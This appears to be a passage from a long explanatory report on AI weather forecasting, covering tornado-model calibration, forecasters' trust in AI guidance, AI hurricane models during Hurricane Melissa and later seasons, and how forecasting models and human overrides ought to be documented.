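Suppose Nadocast made 200 forecasts of 4% on the tornado days and tornadoes followed 8 of them, which is perfect calibration. If it also made 100 such forecasts on the omitted days, which had no tornadoes, the true rate was 8 in 300, or 2.7%. The omission probably matters most for low probabilities, since a model is unlikely to compute a high tornado risk on a day when the whole country has none. Leaving out quiet days may also have made the AUC look slightly worse, because those days include many easy cases with forecasts near zero.

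The test also covered only same-day forecasts, whereas the first Pittsburgh forecast came two days ahead. Forecasts that are well calibrated across the country may not be well calibrated in western Pennsylvania.

### Two hits and 200 forecasts

If tornadoes follow 4% of the time, 200 independent forecasts should produce about 8 hits. Chance alone would make the count vary:

| Hits in 200 forecasts of 4% | Chance, if 4% is right | Interpretation |
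|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1% | The forecasts are probably too high |
| 3 to 13 | 96% | The count is compatible with 4% |
| 14 or more | 3% | The forecasts are probably too low |

Even 200 forecasts can't reliably distinguish a true rate of 3% from one of 5%, because those rates would give about 6 and 10 hits, both well within the middle row.

The Pittsburgh forecasters remember two hits, but Morrison's account does not include how many similar forecasts were followed by no tornado. If there were 50 such forecasts in all, two hits would match a true rate of 4%. If there were 200, two hits would suggest a true rate of about 1%, and Nadocast would have overstated the risk fourfold. If those two forecasts were the only ones, Nadocast's probabilities would look far too low, because two 4% events in a row should happen only once in 625 tries.

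The number of tornadoes is also less surprising than it seems. In the published test, a probability applied to a circle with a radius of 25 miles, and an NWS office covers several such circles. If ten separate circles each have a 4% chance and the outcomes are unrelated, the chance of a tornado in at least one of them is

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%

Real outcomes in neighbouring circles are related, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 4%. Three tornadoes from one group of storms also count as only one successful forecast day. For the same reason, an office can't collect its 200 forecasts from 200 neighbouring points on a single afternoon.

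A proper check therefore needs a log, started on a fixed date, of every day when the forecast for a chosen point reached 3% to 5%. If that happens ten times a year, collecting 200 forecasts would take 20 years. Several offices far apart could pool their logs and finish much sooner, but the result would describe the whole group, not Pittsburgh alone. The log should also include each day's official outlook as a baseline. If that outlook had also shown a 5% tornado risk on 11 and 17 May, the Pittsburgh office could have learned of the risk without Nadocast.

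Colorado State University already posts its machine-learning forecasts on public pages beside the official outlook and the storm reports, as in *Severe Verification Forecasts Issued* (2026). Such pages are useful for this purpose if they also cover quiet days.

The choice of score also affects how heavily forecasters are penalised for dismissing low-probability forecasts. If tornadoes follow 4% of the time, a forecaster who always says 4% gets a Brier score of 0.0384, and one who always says zero gets 0.0400. The difference is so small that a forecaster could dismiss every 4% forecast for years with almost no visible effect on their score. A logarithmic score penalises this habit much more heavily, because a forecast of zero gets an infinitely bad score the first time a tornado occurs.

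### What made guidance seem trustworthy to 16 forecasters

The Pittsburgh forecasters doubted Nadocast because its output did not fit what they saw. *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) examines how forecasters form such judgements. Between October 2021 and May 2022, the researchers interviewed 16 NWS forecasters from 16 offices, with a median of 16 years' experience, for about an hour and a half each.

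Each forecaster saw one of two experimental models, both new to them. Seven saw a random forest that computes the chance of severe hail. Nine saw a neural network that computes whether a storm will be a supercell (a strong rotating storm), part of a line of storms, or disorganised. Storm type matters because different types bring different hazards. The forecasters rated the model's trustworthiness from 0 to 10 after a short introduction, read six sets of details while thinking aloud, and rated it again. They also sorted each set by whether it made the model seem more or less trustworthy:

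| Information shown | More trustworthy | No effect | Less trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Test results | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Developers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive maps (storm type only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Use with a different weather model (storm type only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Input variables (hail only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison with official outlook (hail only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |

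The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, with most at least 7 and none at 10. One forecaster raised their rating from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience with the model, because machine learning can produce spurious results.

Almost every kind of information raised the forecasters' trust, but the study did not include a deliberately bad model, so it cannot show whether they would have spotted one. The strongest reason for caution in the table was that the storm-type network was used with a weather model it had not been trained on. Only two forecasters trusted it less for that reason, while four trusted it more, partly because they knew that weather model and its results looked sensible.

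Cains and colleagues called the product "AI" in some interviews and only "new guidance" in others, and found no meaningful difference in these ratings. *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, based on 29 interviews, also reports that the label did no harm and made some forecasters more enthusiastic. Who developed the product made no difference to about a third of the 16. Test scores did not help the two who lacked the background to interpret them.

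In a survey before the interviews, at least half the forecasters called it essential to know a model's inputs, its test results and how it fails, and to compare its output with observations. Once they saw the models, many also judged them by whether the maps matched their own mental picture of how storms develop. That is a sensible way to catch absurd output, but it favours models whose forecasts match what the forecaster already expects. On 11 May 2024, it would have counted against Nadocast when the model's forecast added useful information.

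Forecasters also put great weight on their own experience. One said that using a product once or twice was not enough. *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) reports similar preliminary results from more than 25 forecasters, who think of trustworthiness in terms of personal use and what they will tell others, while developers concentrate on technical performance. Personal experience works well for ordinary rain, because a forecaster sees dozens of cases in a season. Seeing enough 4% tornado forecasts takes decades, and the tornadoes are much easier to remember than the quiet days.

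### Forecasters with and without AI guidance

Interview ratings record forecasters' opinions of a model but not how they use it. The Hazardous Weather Testbed, where US forecasters and researchers try out new products each spring, provides better evidence. NOAA (2023), the NWS's parent agency, reports that the testbed evaluated one machine-learning project between 2016 and 2019 and eight in 2023. It also reports that the products needed several rounds of feedback before forecasters found them useful.

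*Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment run there in May and early June 2022. Two groups forecast tornadoes, hail and severe wind for one-hour periods on the same afternoons. Both had detailed weather-model forecasts, and one also had probabilities that a machine-learning model computed from those forecasts. The organisers randomly assigned people to the groups, and most spent time in both during the week.

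NWS forecasters predicted all three hazards better with the AI guidance, and their probabilities were better calibrated. Their scores on a measure that combines hits and false alarms rose 20% to 25% for hail and wind and more than 50% for tornadoes, although the tornado result rests on only 70 reports. Because wind reports are flawed, part of the gain for wind may come from matching reports of damage rather than gusts that were actually severe.

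The afternoon of 3 May 2022 resembled the Pittsburgh case but ended differently. The AI guidance highlighted north-west Ohio, where ordinary weather-model output showed only weak winds. The forecasters with the guidance included the area in their forecasts, and reports of severe wind followed. The group without the guidance badly underestimated the event.

The experiment had weaknesses. Only an honour system kept the control group away from the AI maps, and the group with the AI guidance also looked at more weather-model products, which may explain some of its advantage. The volunteers were probably keener on new tools than the average forecaster.

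### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. It can lead a forecaster to act on a false alarm, or to miss a storm because the model gave no alarm. The opposite error, often called algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's answer too readily, as the Pittsburgh office may have done.

There is little direct evidence of automation bias among weather forecasters. Flora and colleagues suggest that some participants may have trusted the AI guidance too much, and they cite research from outside forecasting in which novices were especially prone to this. Their results do not show whether this happened, because following the guidance usually improved the forecasts. When forecasters with the guidance did badly, those without it did too, so there is no clear case in which the AI made a good forecast worse.

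Participants also showed some sign of the opposite tendency. Their confidence fell when the guidance contradicted their expectations, and with little training they were reluctant to rely fully on the guidance. Lower confidence can be the right response to a disagreement, as long as the forecaster then finds out what caused it.

A better test would replace the AI guidance with wrong output on a few randomly chosen days, in a testbed where no public warning depends on the result. Forecasters would show automation bias if they followed the wrong maps as often as the right ones, and aversion if they ignored both equally. AI2ES, the US research institute behind the interviews, cautions that trust is partly emotional, which makes it hard to match to a model's actual reliability. After two memorable successes, an office could easily go from trusting the model too little to trusting it too much.

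### Does looking last protect independent judgement?

Kramar's order has a clear advantage, because forecasters who have already reached a view can see exactly where the model differs from it. A forecaster who sees "4%" first may search the data for reasons to believe it, or adjust only slightly from it. If forecasters also wrote down their view as a probability before opening the map, the office could later check whether the changes they made after seeing the model improved their forecasts.

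This protection is limited, however, because Nadocast computes its probabilities from weather models that forecasters also consult, so both can inherit the same error. A Pittsburgh forecaster who first reads the Storm Prediction Center's outlook may also have been influenced by Nadocast indirectly. In the Stormtrack thread, a contributor involved in the centre's work said that "we do see your guidance", and Hempel later worked there, according to the contributor list in *Analysis of Subjective and Objective Evaluations of Calibrated Tornado Guidance*, by Jahn, Loken and colleagues.

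Checking the model's forecast only after finishing one's own analysis is also hard to repeat from day to day. Nadocast's first forecast for 11 May came two days ahead, so anyone on shift the next day could already have known about it. Forecasters may also defend an analysis they have just finished, so asking why the model differs helps only if they can accept that they missed something.

In the 2022 experiment, most participants who described their routine used the AI guidance at the start to find areas of concern and again at the end to refine their forecasts. No study of weather forecasters appears to have compared consulting the guidance first with consulting it last. A testbed could do so by assigning the order at random each day.

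Either order takes time. Participants without AI guidance usually viewed up to 10 weather-model products, while those with it often viewed 11 or more. Explanations of the AI output gave them still more to review, and some participants barely used them. The forecasters whom Cains and colleagues interviewed already had more information than they could examine, especially during severe weather, and a final check is the easiest step to skip on a busy shift.

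Forecasters can take an extra quarter of an hour two days before a storm, but not during a tornado outbreak, when holding the model back until the end would defeat its purpose. Jim Kurdzo of MIT Lincoln Laboratory told Morrison that AI could help most when forecasters are tracking several dangerous storms and overlook a less obvious one. CIWRO (2025), a research institute at the University of Oklahoma, says that forecasters have used its radar-based tornado probabilities in live warning decisions, though this is the developer's own account. During an outbreak, the model should interrupt the forecaster as soon as its probability passes a set level.

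### Questions for a disagreement

McCloskey, in a student paper on hail forecasts, found that human forecasters add value to a learned model by considering information that it does not use. They can do that only if they work out what lies behind a disagreement. When time allows, a forecaster can ask:

- Do both forecasts refer to the same hazard, area and period?
- Did the model use the latest weather data, and did all of its inputs arrive?
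- Which inputs raised or lowered its probability, and did I look at them?
- What do I know that the model does not, such as a new observation or a local effect?
- Does its training data include storms like this one, in this region and season?
- In all past disagreements of this kind, including quiet days, how often did the hazard follow?
- If the model is right, what inexpensive step should we take now, and which new data would make us change our minds?

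## AI weather models, hurricanes and the forecaster's decision

Nadocast, the tornado model that the Pittsburgh forecasters doubted, takes its inputs from physics-based weather models. A newer kind of AI model replaces the physics-based model and forecasts the weather worldwide for days ahead. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official hurricane forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, used such models in live forecasting for the first time. NHC scores each season's official forecasts against what the storms did, so hurricanes provide unusually good evidence on whether forecasters improve on AI guidance.

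### How the models compute a forecast

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations for motion, heat and moisture in each of them, which takes a supercomputer. An AI model uses a neural network instead. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, describes the weather with 227 numbers, such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights, at each of about a million points up to 28 km apart. The network computes the next state from the last two:

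state in 6 hours = network(state now, state 6 hours ago)

The software then feeds the result back in as the new current state. Twenty such steps make a five-day forecast.

An AI weather model learns from a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather. To make one, a forecasting centre runs a single physics-based model through several decades of past weather and keeps correcting it with observations from the time. During training, the developer's software adjusts the AI model until its six-hour predictions come close to the reanalysis. The AI model solves no physical equations, but a physics-based model helped produce its training data.

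A live forecast starts from an analysis, which is a forecasting centre's best estimate of the current weather. Many newer models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly at random. If 10 of 50 forecasts put a hurricane over an island, the raw estimate of the chance that it will pass over the island is 20%.

Hurricanes are hard for these models because the strongest winds blow in a ring around the eye, and this ring can be narrower than the gap between two grid points. The reanalysis data used to train them therefore shows intense hurricanes as weaker than they were. For its hurricane model, Google DeepMind added a database of observed cyclones to the training data.

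### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa formed over the Caribbean Sea on 21 October 2025 and drifted slowly westwards for days. From the start, two American physics-based models predicted a turn to the north-east, while others predicted that it would stall or drift west. NHC placed its first forecast track between the DeepMind ensemble average and HCCA, an automatic blend that weights models by past performance and corrects their usual errors.

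While Melissa was still a tropical storm, all 50 members of the DeepMind ensemble predicted that it would become a major hurricane (Category 3 or higher on a five-category scale). The storm's lopsided structure made much strengthening seem unlikely in the short term, but the National Hurricane Center followed the guidance and forecast a Category 4 hurricane.

By 25 October, about 40 of the 50 members reached Category 5. The forecaster on duty wrote that Category 5 was possible but the track was still too uncertain to forecast that intensity. In the same discussion, the National Hurricane Center placed its forecast track slightly east of most guidance, partly because the AI models had performed best that season.

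On 28 October, Melissa struck south-western Jamaica with estimated winds of 185 mph, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025). The hurricane tied the record for the strongest Atlantic landfall. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* gives a preliminary death toll of 93, mostly in Jamaica and Haiti.

Reinhart, a senior NHC forecaster, also compares the official forecasts with the models. Magnusson and Prates, in *Hurricane Melissa*, describe the two ensembles run by ECMWF, the European forecasting centre:

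| Forecast | Track | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| NHC official | Only 11 nautical miles off, four days before landfall | Category 4 forecast five days ahead, Category 5 nearly three days ahead |
| DeepMind ensemble (AI) | Level with NHC or slightly better | Larger errors than NHC up to four days ahead |
| ECMWF ensemble (AI) | Turned north too early | Missed the rapid strengthening |
| ECMWF ensemble (physics-based) | Turned north too early | Some members strengthened rapidly, but not enough |

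NHC's caution about forecasting Category 5 probably delayed that forecast by only hours, because it was predicting a Category 5 landfall soon afterwards. Its choice of a more easterly track on 25 October is harder to judge. Around that date, ECMWF's AI ensemble was one of the models that predicted Melissa would turn north earlier than it did, which showed eastern Jamaica at risk instead of the west.

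The two AI ensembles gave opposite guidance on the storm's strength, so the label "the AI forecast" would have been useless to an emergency manager. The forecaster had to know which of the two models had a good record of predicting strength.

### Official forecasts against the models in 2025

NHC's Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compare the official forecasts with the main models on the same set of cases. If a model finishes too late for the forecaster to use, they take its previous run and shift it to the storm's current position. These are the average track errors, in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.15 miles):

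| Hours ahead | Atlantic: NHC | DeepMind | HCCA | Eastern Pacific: NHC | DeepMind | HCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 81.5 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 |

DeepMind's Atlantic error was 18% smaller than NHC's at three days, and its eastern Pacific error was 27% smaller at four. Cangialosi and colleagues say that DeepMind "slightly" outperformed the official Atlantic forecasts up to three days ahead. The lead looks smaller on their skill scale, which measures improvement over a simple baseline:

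skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline uses only the storm's recent movement and the usual behaviour of past storms. Its three-day Atlantic error was 293.5 nautical miles, so NHC's skill was 72% and DeepMind's 77%.

The errors in wind speed, in knots, tell a different story:

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: NHC | DeepMind | HCCA | Eastern Pacific: NHC | DeepMind | HCCA |
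|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| 48 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| 72 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| 96 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| 120 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 14.1 |

In the Atlantic, NHC and DeepMind were about level on wind speed. In the eastern Pacific, NHC did better at every lead time.

Forecasters seem to add skill to an automatic blend. In the Atlantic, NHC's forecasts beat the HCCA blend at seven of the eight lead times NHC verifies, for both track and wind speed. But the forecasters also had DeepMind's output, which may explain part of their advantage. Their track forecasts would have been more accurate at most lead times if they had copied DeepMind's.

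However, nobody could have known this before the season. The verification includes about a dozen models, and choosing the best one afterwards overstates its skill, much as the winner among 600 earthquake forecasters may have been partly lucky. The Atlantic sample is also small, with only 59 five-day forecasts, many of them from the same few storms. It omits the first two storms of the season because DeepMind was not yet available.

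### A second season

The 2026 season is a fairer test because DeepMind's model already stood out when the season began. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), it again had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model in the comparison. The figures come from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, and cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind beat the official track forecasts by up to 30% at five days. The two were about equal on wind speed, which HCCA forecast best.

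These results are preliminary, but the lead in track forecasts has held for two seasons in a row, so it is unlikely to be luck. The results also contradict a claim in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast is better than any individual model. That was true of track forecasts when all the models were physics-based.

As well as aiming for accuracy, NHC tries not to move its forecast back and forth, because officials who order an evacuation on Monday cannot easily cancel it on Tuesday and order it again on Wednesday. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in September 2026, DeepMind had the smallest average track error, but its early forecasts jumped around while NHC's moved steadily east. Franklin thought NHC had settled on the correct track sooner.

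DeepMind's model is probably not unusual among AI models in how much its forecasts change from run to run. McGovern reports that in a 2024 trial, forecasts from three earlier AI models changed more between runs than those from an American physics-based model.

Keeping the official track steady can make it less accurate. If new data correctly move a track 100 miles east and the forecaster moves the official track only halfway, the forecast is 50 miles off until the next update. NHC accepts some loss of accuracy in exchange for steadiness, which could explain part of DeepMind's lead. But software can also smooth a forecast, for example by averaging the latest run with the two before it. Franklin's data would probably be enough to check whether a smoothed DeepMind track would be as steady as NHC's and still more accurate. If it were, steadiness would no longer be an argument for adjusting the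 track by hand.

### Weather outside the training data

AI models that score well on average may still be poor at forecasting weather more extreme than any in their training data. A University of Geneva study by Zhongwei Zhang, Sebastian Engelke and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, tested this on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. It compared ECMWF's main physics-based forecast with AI models including GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. The AI models had larger errors than the physics-based forecast on these records at nearly all lead times. They also predicted too few records, and their errors were larger when the old record was broken by more.

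*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for heat over land. The paper compares AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The AI ensembles did better in every region and at every lead time tested, and they missed fewer records. Wessel and colleagues argue that many of the reported weaknesses of AI models come from comparing single forecasts that were designed to do different things.

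An invented example makes their argument clearer. The heat record is 44 °C, and today's weather leaves an 80% chance of 40 °C and a 20% chance of 46 °C. Developers usually train single-forecast AI models to minimise the squared error, which pushes the forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes:

0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 46 = 41.2 °C

Such a model never predicts a record in this case. A physics-based model computes one possible outcome, so it predicts 46 °C about one time in five. An ensemble of either type of model can show the 20% chance directly.

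This explains why single-forecast AI models predict too few records, but not why their errors are larger. When the temperature reaches 46 °C, the averaged forecast is always 4.8 °C too low. The physics-based forecast is exactly right one time in five and 6 °C too low otherwise, a root-mean-square error of 5.4 °C. If both models had equally good information, the averaged forecast should therefore have the smaller error even on record days. The Geneva researchers found the reverse, so the models they tested probably had a real weakness as well. Newer AI ensembles may have overcome it for heat, but the new study does not cover cold or wind.

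In a 2025 experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested cyclone forecasts more directly by training several versions of an AI model called FourCastNet. They trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without Category 3 to 5 cyclones. Both forecast ordinary global weather about equally well, but the version trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast the strength of later Category 5 cyclones. Versions trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin kept some skill in that basin, so the model could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another.

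An emergency manager could not have spotted the weak version from its overall score. A developer who claims that a model can forecast unprecedented storms should therefore repeat this kind of test by removing the strongest storms from the training data and then having the model forecast them.

Melissa was one of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes on record, but it does not settle the question. The decades that AI models usually learn from include two hurricanes with lower central pressures, Gilbert in 1988 and Wilma in 2005.

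Storms can also move in unusual ways. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. When a storm turns suddenly, people who expected it to miss them may need to evacuate.

Newer models do better on cyclones as well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. It used a score that rewards an ensemble for being close to the outcome and for not being more spread out than necessary:

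score = average distance from the members to the outcome − ½ × average distance between two members

The two AI models in operational use beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than across the globe. However, the range of storm strengths they forecast still resembled that of the reanalysis they were first trained on, even after further training on ECMWF's more detailed analyses. A bias in the original training data can therefore persist after a later correction.

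ECMWF has instead tried to correct its AI model's underestimates of storm strength after the forecast is made. Local 10 reports that a correction introduced in August 2026 cut the wind-speed error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. The correction applies only to the single forecast, so forecasters should still expect ECMWF's AI ensemble to underestimate hurricane strength.

### Faulty and missing observations

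Every global forecast, AI or physics-based, also depends on the analysis it starts from. To produce one, a forecasting centre takes its previous forecast for the current hour and corrects it with new observations from satellites, weather stations, balloons, ships and aircraft. For a single quantity the correction is

analysis = forecast + w × (observation − forecast)

w = forecast error² ÷ (forecast error² + observation error²)

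Each error here is a typical size, estimated from past performance. When the instrument is more accurate relative to the forecast, w is closer to 1 and the analysis is closer to the observation.

Centres screen the observations before and during this step. The details vary, but the usual checks are:

- Software discards impossible values, duplicates and reports from the wrong position, such as a ship on dry land.
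- A list excludes instruments that have been unreliable for weeks.
- A bias correction removes steady errors, especially from satellite sensors.
- A comparison with the short forecast rejects observations that differ too much from it.
- A comparison with nearby observations reduces the weight of any that disagree with the rest.

Checking a reading against the forecast has the same weakness here as it does for river gauges, because an extreme event can look like a fault. For example, a short-range forecast might put a hurricane's central pressure at 952 hPa, with a typical error of 12 hPa, while an instrument dropped into the eye from an aircraft measures 892 hPa, with a typical error of 4 hPa. The difference is 60 hPa, or about 4.7 combined standard errors. With a limit of five standard errors, the software would accept the reading and move the analysis to 898 hPa, but with a limit of four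 it would reject the reading and leave the hurricane far too weak in the analysis.

Aircraft measured Melissa well, but ECMWF's analyses of the storm still had an error of about that size, around 60 hPa. Magnusson and Prates ask whether the storm was too small for the system to represent and whether the system could use the measurements better, but they do not blame the screening.

Missing observations are harder to notice, because the analysis fills the gaps with values from the earlier forecast. A typical AI model receives the complete grid with no indication of how many instruments, if any, contributed to each value. The forecaster should also look at a map of the observations that went into the analysis, particularly around the storm.

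Extra observations seem to help. From 2021 to 2025, NHC's Atlantic track forecasts were more accurate when US coastal watches and warnings were in effect, and Cangialosi and colleagues think the additional data from aircraft are the reason. Those storms may also have been easier to forecast because they were close to the well-observed US coast.

There is less direct evidence on AI forecasts. Andrew Tupper, chief of early warning services at the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), told the Fiji Sun (*‘Don’t switch your brain off’*, 2026) that AI has a poor record of recognising junk data. This is a particular concern in the Pacific islands, where observations are sparse and some stations' readings are never shared. Most current global AI models start from data that a forecasting centre has screened, but researchers are building models that start from raw observations, and those will need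 their own checks.

AI models may also respond too weakly to small errors in their starting data. In the real atmosphere and in good physics-based models, tiny differences in the starting state grow quickly. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce this rapid early growth. If a forecaster reruns such a model with slightly altered starting data and gets nearly the same result, the forecast may still be unreliable.

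A better check on a suspect observation is to produce the analysis with and without it, then run the AI model from both. If the hurricane reaches Jamaica in only one of the two forecasts, someone needs to examine that observation before anyone relies on the result.

### When related models agree

Forecasters gain confidence when several models agree, but AI models can agree because they share the same errors. In the 2024 trial that McGovern describes, all three AI models started from the same American analysis, so an error in it could have affected all of them. Most AI models also learn from the same ECMWF reanalysis, in which hurricanes are too weak, and they can repeat that error. Hogsett, in the National Weather Service interview, describes AI models as new, independent guidance whose errors differ from those of physics-based models. This is partly true, because a neural network and a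 set of equations can fail in different ways.

The benefit of averaging several models depends on how strongly their errors are related. If each of n models has a typical error of σ, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If four models each have a typical error of 100 miles and their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the average of their forecasts is typically off by 50 miles. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by 92 miles, and using 50 models instead of four would reduce that only to about 90 miles.

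ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles both predicted that Hurricane Melissa would turn north earlier than it did, in forecasts from 20 to 22 October and again around 25 October. A forecaster who treated their agreement as independent confirmation would have become more confident in a wrong forecast. The wide spread of tracks within each ensemble was a better guide, because it showed how uncertain the turn was.

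The 40 DeepMind members that reached Category 5 all came from the same AI system, so they were not independent forecasts. They amount to an 80% chance only if the ensemble is well calibrated, which cannot be determined from one hurricane.

NHC uses DeepMind's model as guidance, so the official forecast is not an independent check on the AI. If Google's public hurricane map matches the official track, the match gives an emergency manager very little extra evidence that the track is right.

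AI models that start from the same analysis of the atmosphere may agree on a hurricane's track because they share that analysis's errors. A forecaster can check this by running one model from both the American and the European analysis. If the two tracks differ widely, the agreement came largely from the shared analysis. If they stay close, errors in the analysis are a less likely explanation, though the models may still share faults in their training data.

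### How much to leave to the forecaster

WMO and the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, both want people to remain in charge. Tupper welcomes AI but says official, accountable agencies must stay at the centre of warning systems, partly because nobody can take an AI model to court. He also worries that people may get contradictory advice from several apps during a cyclone. The Met Office says meteorologists will remain an integral part of its forecasts and warnings. Ramsdale, its fellow in operational meteorology, makes the case for human expertise in *Beyond the forecast* (2026). Kirstine Dale, also of the Met Office, told AI Magazine (2026) that physics still matters because AI models may struggle with rare but physically possible extremes.

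The accountability argument is sound, but it does not require a forecaster to draw every track. An agency can be responsible for an automatic forecast, as USGS is for automatic earthquake alerts. Dale's argument about rare extremes still applies to unprecedented cyclones, but the results from Wessel and colleagues weaken it for heat.

The case for more automation rests mainly on the track scores. If forecasters make the best available track less accurate, officials evacuate the wrong places. AI models also need far less computing power, which could give small weather services detailed forecasts they could not otherwise afford. AI could also do some routine writing. Meteorologists draft all of the Met Office's nearly 300 text forecasts, and the agency has tested whether AI could do some of that work, according to Bell's *The Met Office just taught AI to watch weather data*. Tupper suggests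 that AI could translate an official cyclone warning into every local language while the forecasters concentrate on the storm.

This evidence falls well short of supporting full automation. Forecasters matched or beat DeepMind's model on wind speed in 2025, and with Hurricane Melissa they did better than every model up to four days ahead. They can also recognise a bad analysis or a missing aircraft report that the model cannot detect. If their only job were to approve a finished forecast, automation bias would make these problems harder for them to spot.

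A reasonable compromise for hurricanes would be to start from a smoothed AI track and let forecasters change it when they have a reason, such as a faulty observation or a likely sudden turn. If they recorded the reason for each change, the National Hurricane Center could see after a few seasons which reasons had led to better forecasts.

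## What the written record of a forecasting model should contain

Forecasters' reasons for changing an AI forecast are only one part of the record that a model needs. Someone who doubts a forecast at 3 a.m., or investigates it a year later, has to know what data the developer used, how the model did in testing, which readings the software rejected that night and who changed the result. Six kinds of document cover this:

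| Document | What it records | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Where the training data came from and their known faults | When the data change |
| Model card | What the model is for, how well it performs and where it fails | With each new version |
| Reporting checklist | How the developer built and tested the model | With each new study |
| Flag log | Observations that quality control flagged or rejected | Continuously |
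| Version history | Changes to the model, its inputs and its settings | At each change |
| Override record | Forecasts that a person changed or withheld, and why | At each decision |

### Datasheets, model cards and REFORMS

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that machine learning datasets come with a datasheet, like the one that lists an electronic component's operating characteristics and test results. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists the standard questions, which include why someone made the dataset, how they acquired the data, and whether its composition affects later uses. For a hail archive, the last question matters most, because a developer needs to know not only that the reports came from spotters, police and the public, but also how many rural hailstorms nobody reported.

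According to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), a model card describes the finished model's performance, intended use and limitations, along with basic facts such as the developer, the version and a contact for questions.

For the tests themselves, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, offer a checklist of 32 items in eight groups, agreed by 19 researchers from several fields. Several items match faults described in earlier sections. Researchers have to report:

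- how they dealt with impossible or corrupt samples;
- whether they prepared the data and built the model without using information from the test set;
- what they did about related or duplicate cases in the training and test sets;
- why their baselines are appropriate;
- how uncertain their scores are;
- where they do not expect the findings to hold.

REFORMS is a checklist for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Kapoor and colleagues exclude models that an organisation runs only for their predictions, because checking whether the predictions come true is a better test than any checklist. That is right for forecasts of the next day's rain, but when a hazard strikes once in several decades, the outcomes arrive too slowly to protect anyone. The checklist is therefore worth completing for operational models of such hazards as well.

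### Flags, versions and overrides

A log of flagged readings should keep each raw reading, when it was measured, when it arrived, which test it failed and what the software did with it. A reviewer later adds whether the reading was right. If the software deletes the raw value, nobody can discover that a flagged reading came from a record flood. The log should also name each station's power supply and data link, so that a reviewer can quickly see a shared cause like the one in Nevada.

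Such a log can be used to score the quality-control tests. Suppose a rate-of-change test rejected 500 river readings in five years, of which 480 were faults and 20 were accurate readings, each from a different flash flood. Then 96% of its rejections were correct. But if the river had only 25 flash floods in those years, the test rejected readings from four out of five of them.

The version history has to cover the model's inputs as well as the model itself, because a forecast can also change when an agency upgrades the weather model that supplies the inputs, moves a radar or alters a quality-control limit. If each saved forecast carries a version number, a reviewer can compare scores before and after a change. Otherwise, a count of hits over ten years may mix the results of several models.

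An override record should include the model's probability, the forecaster's probability, the time, the reason and the outcome. If forecasters often lower a 40% chance of hail to 10%, the change improves the Brier score only if hail follows less than 25% of the time, the midpoint between the two figures. The software should save both probabilities even when they are the same, because a log of changes alone would omit the bad forecasts that people accepted.

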